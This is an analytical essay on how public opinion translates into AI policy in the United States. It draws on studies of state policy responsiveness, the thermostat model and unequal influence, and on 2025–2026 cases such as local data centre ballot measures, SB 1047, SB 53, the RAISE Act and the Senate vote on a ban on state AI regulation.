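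The more popular a policy was on average, the more support it generally needed in a state to become law there. Legislatures were evidently not responding to the absolute size of a majority. How a state's support compared with other states' support for the same policy predicted its laws better than whether that support passed 50%. A national poll at 75% shows only that an idea is popular, and the housing laws show that popular policies can still fail to pass.

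Inertia explains part of the mismatch, since doing nothing is easier than passing a law. Lax and Phillips doubt that inertia explains all of it, because states had debated bans on job and housing discrimination since the 1970s. They also considered whether laws shape opinion instead of the reverse. For civil unions and hate crimes, they had enough polls from before states acted to repeat the test using only those polls, and the results were similar.

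### When general ideology matters more

Lax and Phillips also compared the effects of opinion on each policy and state ideology, again measured by how many people called themselves liberal or conservative. Opinion on the specific policy was by far the stronger predictor. With other influences held at their averages, the estimated chance of a state having a policy was 2% at 41% support, 23% at 55% and 84% at 70%.

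The balance changed with salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets. Lax and Phillips measured salience by counting *New York Times* stories about each policy from 2000 to 2005. The counts ranged from 49 for health benefits to 2,098 for marriage.

| Salience of the policy | Extra chance of adoption from one more point of support | Support needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 points | 57% |
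| Average | 3 points | 62% |
| Low | 1 point | 73% |

On the most prominent policies, a liberal state and a conservative state with the same level of public support for a law were about equally likely to have it, but on obscure policies the liberal state was much more likely to. Lax and Phillips argue that legislators know less about what their constituents want when an issue gets little attention, so they rely on whether voters are broadly liberal or conservative. Legislators are also less likely to be punished on these issues if they guess wrong or follow their own preferences.

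This is the most direct answer to which kind of opinion predicts a law. Specific opinion predicts better when an issue is prominent, and general ideology matters more when it isn't. Most rules for frontier AI developers are obscure, so a legislator in a conservative state could reasonably treat a testing bill as "more regulation" and vote against it, even though most of the state's voters would support it if asked. More publicity should help such a bill where it is popular, but it would also attract opponents and give party leaders a reason to take sides. Lax and Phillips's results don't show what happens after that.

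The thresholds don't transfer to AI. Lax and Phillips note that a question's wording can raise or lower every state's estimate, which would move the threshold too, and support for California's SB 1047 differed by 37 points between polls. AI bills also face opposition from business groups, which mostly stayed out of the gay rights debates that Lax and Phillips studied. The strongest organised opponents in those debates were religious conservatives, and a powerful religious interest group made a state less likely to adopt the policies, even at the same level of public support. If technology companies had a similar effect, an AI rule would need more public support to be adopted.

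### How often majorities get their way

The pattern also holds outside gay rights. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) extended the method to 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Policy was again highly responsive to specific opinion, even after controlling for other influences, but it matched the majority only half the time. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, which uses newer data, confirms the shortfall but finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger.

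Polls introduce error into these comparisons because people may answer a survey question differently from how they would vote on a law. Matsusaka (2025, *Journal of Politics*) avoided this by collecting 4,192 votes by legislators in 10 states on 33 laws that opponents later challenged in a referendum. Legislators and their constituents therefore voted on the same text. Legislators voted with the majority of their constituents 66% of the time, which is within the range of other estimates for legislators' votes. Opponents are more likely to force a referendum on a law they think voters dislike, so the laws in this sample may be ones on which legislators had misjudged public opinion.

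Individual legislators can match their constituents' opinions more often than laws do because a bill must also get through committees, a second chamber and a possible veto. For example, *Gay Rights in Congress* reports that the Employment Non-Discrimination Act had not yet passed both chambers, although majorities in every state and nearly every House district supported it.

Lax and Phillips were able to compare state and federal policy on seven issues. Federal policy matched the national majority on only one of them, while 58% of state policies matched the majority in their state. Replacing the state policies with federal policy would have cut that figure to 26%. This is a reason for caution about preempting state AI laws, though the effect would depend on the content of the federal policy. A national standard that followed national opinion on every issue would have raised the figure to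 84%, because opinion in most states was on the same side.

### The thermostat

Opinion also reacts to policy. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which asks for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. In *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995), the public's relative preference, *R*, is its preferred level of policy, *P\**, minus the current level, *P*:

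*R* = *P\** − *P*

A positive *R* means that people want more, and a negative *R* means that they want less. *R* can fall because people's preferences have changed or because policy has moved towards them.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100, and the public consists of ten equal groups whose preferred levels are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The median preference is 50. The government tightens the rules in steps while everyone's preference stays the same.

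| Current strictness | Relative preference of the median | Share who say "too little regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +40 | 90% |
| 30 | +20 | 70% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 70 | −20 | 30% |

When a law raises strictness from 10 to 30, the share of the public wanting more falls from 90% to 70%, but support for the law itself doesn't change. If people prefer whichever level is closer to their own ideal, the 80% whose ideal is above 20 prefer 30 to 10 both before and after the law passes.

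Under this model, demand for "more regulation" of AI should fall once significant rules pass, even if the public hasn't turned against them. To detect a backlash, pollsters would have to ask about the law itself. The prediction assumes that preferences stay the same. If a serious AI accident raised everyone's ideal level of regulation by 20 points at the same time as the law passed, the share wanting more would not fall.

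AI policy has so far provided little evidence for testing the model. Demand for more AI regulation rose between YouGov's two polls, while Congress passed no AI law. Under the model, demand would have risen because people's preferences grew stricter or because they came to think the technology had outgrown the existing rules.

Wlezien tested the model on federal spending, using yearly survey questions about whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the percentage saying "too much" from the percentage saying "too little" to get net support for more spending. From 1977 to 1991, each 1% rise in the money Congress approved for defence lowered net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points, after he allowed for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union.

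The public's reaction to social spending was weaker and less specific. Changes in welfare spending reliably affected demand for more of it, but changes in spending on cities, education, the environment or health had no reliable effect on demand in the same area. A 1% rise in total social spending, however, lowered net support across the five areas by about 0.18 points. Wlezien suggests that people hear in general terms that a president has cut "social programs" without learning which ones. A well-publicised AI act could therefore reduce demand for more regulation, while a technical rule on safety reports might go unnoticed.

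Wlezien's average of net support for the five social areas tracked Stimson's index of policy mood, with a correlation of 0.97. Mood largely measures how much more or less government people want than they think they have, so it can become more conservative because a liberal government has given people what they wanted.

### Whether the thermostat applies to AI

Coggins and colleagues doubt that people know enough about spending for Wlezien's account to work. They argue that people infer what policy is from which party holds the White House. Many people took the Affordable Care Act to be very liberal, for example, because it passed under a Democratic president with Democratic votes, although its central requirement to buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. If this is right, opinion should move against the president's party only on issues where the parties regularly disagree.

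They measured how far opinion moved away from the president's party in an average year, on 21 issues they classed as consistently partisan and 10 they didn't. Opinion moved away on 20 of the 21 partisan issues, and about half of those shifts were statistically significant. It did so on four of the other 10, and none of those shifts was significant.

Opinion on business regulation, one of the partisan issues, moved away from the president's party by about 0.4 points a year, or a little over three points in an eight-year presidency. Opinion on the overall scope of government moved nearly twice as fast. Opinion on science and technology, one of the non-partisan issues, moved towards the president's party by about 1.5 points a year, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Coggins and colleagues chose the categories themselves and call their judgements partly subjective, but say they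 made them without looking at the results.

AI could belong to either group. If voters come to see AI rules as another form of business regulation, demand for them should fall under the next Democratic president, even before any law passes, and some of today's support among Republicans may disappear. If AI remains a technology issue without regular party conflict, a change of president should matter much less. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, the book that presents this research, adds another type of issue, on which opinion follows a long trend as society's values shift, as it did on equal rights. A steady rise in concern about AI through several presidencies would be a sign that AI is this type of issue.

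### Unequal influence

These studies all treat the public as a single body of opinion, but Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared the influence of different groups on 1,779 proposed federal policies that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They used the views of people at the 90th percentile of income to represent economic elites, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

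Average citizens' preferences seemed to matter when Gilens and Page looked at them alone, but had almost no independent effect once the model included the views of the affluent and of interest groups. A proposal that one in five affluent people supported became policy about 18% of the time, and one that four in five supported did so about 45% of the time. Policies that 80% of the public favoured became law only about 43% of the time. Most of the questions were about specific proposals, so that figure is a sobering comparison for an AI rule that polls at 80%.

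Critics think Gilens and Page overstate the difference between the affluent and everyone else. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that because the two groups usually agree, average citizens often get the policies they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of them, and when they disagreed, the rich won only 53% of the time. Such similar views also make it hard to separate the two groups' influence statistically.

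The criticism matters less for AI if most high earners also support the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, high earners leaned the same way as other people, though less strongly. The result about interest groups is more worrying for supporters of AI rules, because the companies with the most to lose are wealthy and well organised. Branham and colleagues' figures are about income groups, so they don't address that result.

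### What politicians believe voters want

Legislators who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked more than 3,700 American politicians to estimate their constituents' opinions on a range of issues, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made larger errors.

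Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found a similar problem in a survey of senior congressional staff, who advise members on how to vote (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2019). The staff systematically misjudged opinion in their districts and states, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged it more. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

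These errors are one way general distrust of regulation could defeat a specific rule that most people want. Suppose 65% of a district supports safety tests for AI models, but its representative believes that only 45% do. A representative trying to follow the majority would then vote against the tests. Often hearing voters complain about regulation, or hearing from companies more than from supporters of a rule, would make that mistake more likely. Together with Lax and Phillips's finding about low-salience issues, this suggests that general attitudes influence AI policy partly through what legislators assume voters want.

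Neither study asked about AI, and legislators could make the opposite mistake there. A legislator who has seen national polls on AI might overestimate how much constituents care about it. Researchers could test this by asking legislators to estimate support for a named AI rule in their districts and comparing their answers with district opinion as measured by Lax and Phillips's method.

### State opinion and state AI laws

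No published study appears to have tested whether states with more public support for AI rules are more likely to pass them. This would be hard to test because opinion on AI varies so little between states. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, support for testing AI systems was only 11 points higher in the most Democratic-leaning states than in the most Republican-leaning ones. By comparison, support for same-sex marriage in Lax and Phillips's data ranged from 23% in Alabama and Mississippi to 56% in Massachusetts.

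If AI testing behaved like one of their low-salience policies, where each point of support added about one point to the chance of a law, that difference in support would make the most Democratic-leaning states only about 11 points more likely to have a testing law. Any larger gap between the two groups of states would probably come from party control, because Democratic and Republican legislators differed widely over formal regulation in Jacobson and colleagues' survey.

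A majority in nearly every state probably supports testing of this kind, so congruence would be easier to study than responsiveness. A researcher would only need to count the states with a matching law. But each poll question would have to describe what the law requires. Referendums on AI laws would allow a better test, like Matsusaka's, because voters and legislators would have judged the same text.

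## What happened when AI rules reached ballots and legislatures

At the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorts the measures by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
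|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban them with exceptions, or ban only large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without binding force | 2 | Approved |
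| Express support, without binding force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land so that companies could build data centres | 4 | Defeated |
| Allow data centres on a particular site | 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold a village's terms for negotiating with a data centre company | 1 | Defeated |
| Require a review of large projects | 1 | Defeated |

The wording of the measures can't explain this result. "Yes" won 27 of the 28 measures where it meant limits, and lost all 13 where it meant support for data centres. Voters who tend to agree with any proposal, or to vote "no" when unsure, would have produced a different pattern.

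The 41 places were not a random sample of the country. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a company wants to build or residents have organised. Nine of the measures were not binding. Still, voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held before 3 November.

### How the votes compare with the polls

National polls also showed opposition to local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in summer 2026, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Strong opposition accounted for the whole increase, rising from 31% to 44%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in late September, Quinnipiac found 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US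 ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters would oppose one.

Opposition may have stopped rising by the summer, although these figures seem to show it climbing until election day. The questions differed, and Annenberg's let people choose "neither", which a quarter did in the summer. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in the spring and 81% in the summer, compared with 77% in Quinnipiac's poll. Either way, the polls predicted the winning side almost everywhere.

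The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city would have needed an independent review of a large project's technical information, a public hearing and written findings before approving the project. The rule would not have affected a data centre the city had already cleared the way for in 2025. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centres. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters blamed the measure's defeat largely on a campaign against it.

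Local circumstances are enough to explain the result in Harwood, where 430 votes were cast. Harwood's was the only measure that asked for a general review, but its result is weak evidence that people like bans and dislike procedures. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a measure that, like Harwood's, covered developments in general. It requires voters' approval for any project above certain limits on land, electricity or water, and sets standards for the project's effect on the community.

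### Why data centres are weak evidence about frontier AI

Some reasons to vote against data centres have little to do with what AI models can do. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Someone with no worries about AI could vote for a ban to keep their road quiet, and someone who feared AI could welcome a data centre for the tax revenue.

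Annenberg's two surveys suggest that opposition to local data centres and views on AI regulation are separate opinions. Opposition to local data centres rose between the surveys, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. If both answers expressed the same attitude to AI, they should have moved together.

The measures also didn't offer voters a milder way to act on concerns about AI, such as the AI standards that drew many people away from a data centre ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll. None of the 17 full or partial bans stopped companies from developing AI elsewhere, so they don't contradict the polls in which most people didn't choose to halt AI development.

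Who bears the costs also differs. A resident near a proposed data centre can picture the noise and the electricity bill, and would lose little that is visible if construction were limited. A safety test for frontier models would protect everyone slightly and cost a few companies a great deal. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that rules like the second are hard to pass, because the companies have a strong reason to fight them and few people have a strong reason to push for them. Such rules usually need a scandal or a determined sponsor to pass.

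### Background checks for gun sales

Large majorities in polls can shrink or disappear when people vote. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on requiring background checks for most private gun sales. National polls regularly found that more than 80% of Americans favoured such checks, and a poll in Maine that September found about 60% support for the state's measure. Maine's measure failed with 48% of the vote, and Nevada's passed with just over 50%, a margin of fewer than 10,000 votes.

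Spending by opponents doesn't explain the shortfall, because supporters, funded largely by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, outspent the National Rifle Association and its allies several times over in Maine and about three to one in Nevada. Opponents argued that the rules would cover ordinary people who lent a gun to a friend or a hunting partner. Pollsters had asked about the general idea, but the campaigns were about a legal text that raised awkward cases like these.

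Place and party also mattered. Nevada's measure won a majority in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and lost in the other 16 counties. Many rural gun owners may have favoured checks in principle but distrusted a measure that a national gun control group had paid for. If so, they used the group's backing as a cue, much as voters use party names.

After voters approved the law, Nevada's attorney general declared it unenforceable because it relied on the FBI to run the checks and the FBI declined. The state had no working requirement until the legislature passed a replacement in 2019.

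### Washington State's carbon taxes

Washington State has voted twice on charging for carbon dioxide emissions, both times at a starting price of $15 a ton. The 2016 proposal was a tax that would have returned the money through cuts in other taxes, and it received 41% of the vote. The 2018 proposal was a fee that would have paid for clean energy and other environmental projects, and it received 43%. A month before the 2018 vote, a Crosscut/Elway poll found 50% in favour, 36% against and 14% undecided. Even if everyone undecided had voted "no", the measure would have tied, so some of its supporters must have changed their minds or stayed at home.

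Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor studied both votes in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019). By comparing changes in support in Washington with changes elsewhere, they estimated that the campaigns lowered support by about 20 points. The average precinct voted against the proposals because of resistance to higher energy prices. Ideology explained about 90% of the differences between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 tax cuts and liberals preferred the 2018 green spending, but neither design attracted enough of the other side to pass.

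The campaign against the 2018 measure spent about $31 million, roughly twice what supporters spent, and most of the money came from oil companies. Opponents had spent far less in 2016 and won by a similar margin. The extra money probably helped defeat the 2018 measure, but it can't be the main reason both proposals lost.

The state legislature passed a carbon pricing law anyway, in 2021. When opponents put its repeal on the ballot in 2024, about 62% voted to keep it. The law's defenders had more money this time, and voters were judging an existing programme, with projects that depended on its revenue. Opinion of the Affordable Care Act also improved after Republicans tried to repeal it.

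These votes suggest that a proposal loses support when the campaign focuses on a cost that voters would bear themselves. Data centre limits had an advantage because the visible costs came from the data centres rather than the limits. Safety tests for frontier models would also impose few direct costs on voters, so they might keep more support than a carbon tax. Opponents would have to persuade people that the tests threatened jobs or the AI tools they use, as the California Chamber of Commerce tried to do with SB 1047.

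The background check votes suggest that advantage is unreliable. Most people would have paid nothing for the checks, and the polls were as favourable as those on AI testing. No American state has yet held a referendum on testing frontier models, so nobody knows how much of the 86% support that Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards would remain in a vote.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

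The clearest case of a legislature voting in line with the polls on AI came on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Under the provision, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. In their University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that April, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Party made no significant difference to support once they controlled for factors such as age, education and ideology.

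Eichen and colleagues note that the vote matched public opinion but don't claim that opinion caused it. Their question was about strict regulation, not whether the states or the federal government should do the regulating. In other polls that covered the ban, more people opposed it than supported it, so senators could vote against it without much fear of their voters.

Organised opposition explains more. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the ban, which threatened their powers. Republican senators heard objections from officials in their own party, and could act on them without guessing what voters thought.

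The margin also overstates how many senators objected to the ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the push for it, had agreed on a weaker version with his colleague Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it on the record, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The House had passed the budget bill with the ban in it six weeks earlier, by a single vote. Procedure can explain why the House accepted the provision and the Senate removed it. House members voted on it as part of a huge bill about taxes and spending, and at least one Republican who voted for the bill said afterwards that she had not known about the ban. Senators voted on the provision by itself. Public opinion can't explain the difference, because it was much the same in May as in July.

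Supporters of state regulation also had the easier task, because they only needed Congress to do nothing. Inaction in Congress usually protects companies from new rules, but here it left states free to make them. The same advantage helped to defeat the second attempt, through the defence bill that autumn. Trump's executive order in December 2025 didn't need a vote. An order can tell federal lawyers to sue states and tell agencies to attach conditions to funding, but it can't repeal a state law.

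### From California's SB 1047 to narrower laws

Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, and polls by the AI Policy Institute found about 60% support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote, but it has not done so in more than four decades.

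Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The bill drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto, and the AI developer Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

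| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (as agreed with the governor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Time limit for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

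In both states the public heard about AI rules from the same kinds of polls before and after the governor acted, but the bill changed. In a simple model, a veto can produce this result even when most people want something stricter. The model uses the ten equal groups from the thermostat example, whose preferences are spread evenly over a 0 to 100 scale of strictness. Existing rules are at 10, and the governor prefers 25. Everyone favours whichever option is closer to their own preferred level.

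| Bill | Share of the public that prefers it to existing rules | Governor's distance from the bill | Governor's distance from existing rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness 50 | 70% | 25 | 15 | Veto |
| Strictness 30 | 80% | 5 | 15 | Signature |

The governor will sign any bill between 10 and 40 and veto anything stricter. Large majorities support each bill, so a poll on either would not show which one could become law. If lobbying moved the governor's preferred level from 25 to 15, the strictest bill the governor would sign would fall from 40 to 20, with no change in public opinion.

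Public opinion still plausibly affected the outcome. A governor whose voters opposed AI regulation would have had little reason to commission a report after the veto or to sign a second bill. The polls can help explain why California and New York have frontier AI laws at all, but the vetoes, negotiations and companies' positions better explain why those laws require plans and reports instead of controlling which models developers may release.

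### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, although several bills were pending. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of them in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, an idea about as popular as any in the polls.

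A bill like this can fail without any legislator voting against it. Senate bills on technology usually go to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and a chair can decline to schedule a vote. On the Senate floor, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Any bill that has not passed when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

Public opinion may have discouraged Congress from overriding the states, since members would have had to vote for something unpopular. It has been less able to make Congress act. Few voters will know that a committee never took up a testing bill, so few will hold the committee's members responsible.

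### How much voters care

Whether voters would punish a legislator over AI depends on how important the issue is to them, and 2026 estimates of the share who consider it important range from almost nobody to more than half. Each month, Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and they can name more than one. From January to July, the share who mentioned computers or technology was 1% in April and lower in every other month. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July, 2% of a Pew sample named technology or AI as the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss.

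| Question | Date | Share choosing AI or technology | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words (Gallup) | January–July | 1% or less | Immigration, 12% in July |
| One issue for candidates to discuss, in people's own words (Daniller and colleagues) | July | 2% | Economic issues, 27% |
| Data centre construction is "extremely important" to vote (Gallup) | October | 30% | Iran, 47% |
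| AI is among the most important issues for vote (AP-NORC) | October | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in vote (NBC exit poll) | November | 56% | – |

Most of the range comes from how the question is asked. People answering in their own words have to think of AI themselves and choose it over other issues. If a pollster asks whether AI matters, they can say yes to it and to several other issues.

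Daniller and colleagues' survey shows how much the question format matters. Half the sample answered in their own words and the other half chose from a list. Healthcare drew 4% on the open question and 19% on the list, and the economy drew 27% and 47%. The share who gave no issue was 27% on the open question and 2% on the list. AI was not on the list, so the experiment can't show how much its share would have risen if it had been.

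Comparisons within a single poll are more informative than the percentages themselves. EconoTimes reports that in an AP-NORC poll, 69% said healthcare was among the most important issues for their vote, 64% said the same of the Iran war, and 35% said it of AI. Hartig (2026) found in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters in a Pew survey called the economy very important to their vote. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war also ranked highest in Gallup's October poll.

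The exit poll's 56% is harder to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres, which were on many local ballots and were a theme of several campaigns. The figure would include people who were angry about a nearby building site, whatever they thought of frontier AI. It is good evidence that data centres mattered to many voters in November, but it can't show how many cared about testing or disclosure.

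Only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues. Rising local opposition over the following months may have surprised them, but their forecast was not necessarily wrong, since several other issues still ranked above AI in October.

People can worry about AI and still care more about the price of food when they vote. In Daniller and colleagues' survey, 49% were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Lax and Phillips found that public opinion has less influence on a specific policy when the issue has low salience. This leaves a frontier AI bill more exposed to lobbying than a data centre dispute.

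Neither party had turned AI into a clear advantage by the summer. When asked which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% of respondents said neither, 24% chose the Republicans and 21% the Democrats. The share agreeing with neither party was 21% on immigration and 33% on the budget deficit. A party could still win over many of those who chose neither on AI, but they may also have given the subject little thought.

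### Candidates and campaign money

In Texas, public pressure seems to have changed policy before the election and then unseated the governor. On 21 September, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Hinojosa won, and according to Stanciuc, Democrats who campaigned against the build-out also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

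These wins are weak evidence that data centres decided the elections, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and in Pew's July survey 42% of registered voters said their vote for Congress would be a vote against Trump. To tell whether the issue won votes, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats who didn't. The clearest case of voters punishing officials over AI infrastructure was in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, where residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre.

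AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the election, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules over differing state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

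Comparing how similar legislators voted on AI bills before and after a political committee entered races in their state would measure the effect of this money better than counting how many of each group's candidates won. Committees often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and their advertisements can attack an opponent over something unrelated to AI. Spending may also influence legislation without changing any election result, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target.

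The election may affect state AI laws mainly by changing which party controls the legislatures. Bonatesta counts ten chambers that moved from Republican to Democratic control, including both in Arizona and both in Wisconsin. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Democratic legislators were much more supportive of formal AI regulation than Republicans were. More AI bills could therefore pass in these states in 2027 even if voters' opinions of AI rules don't change.
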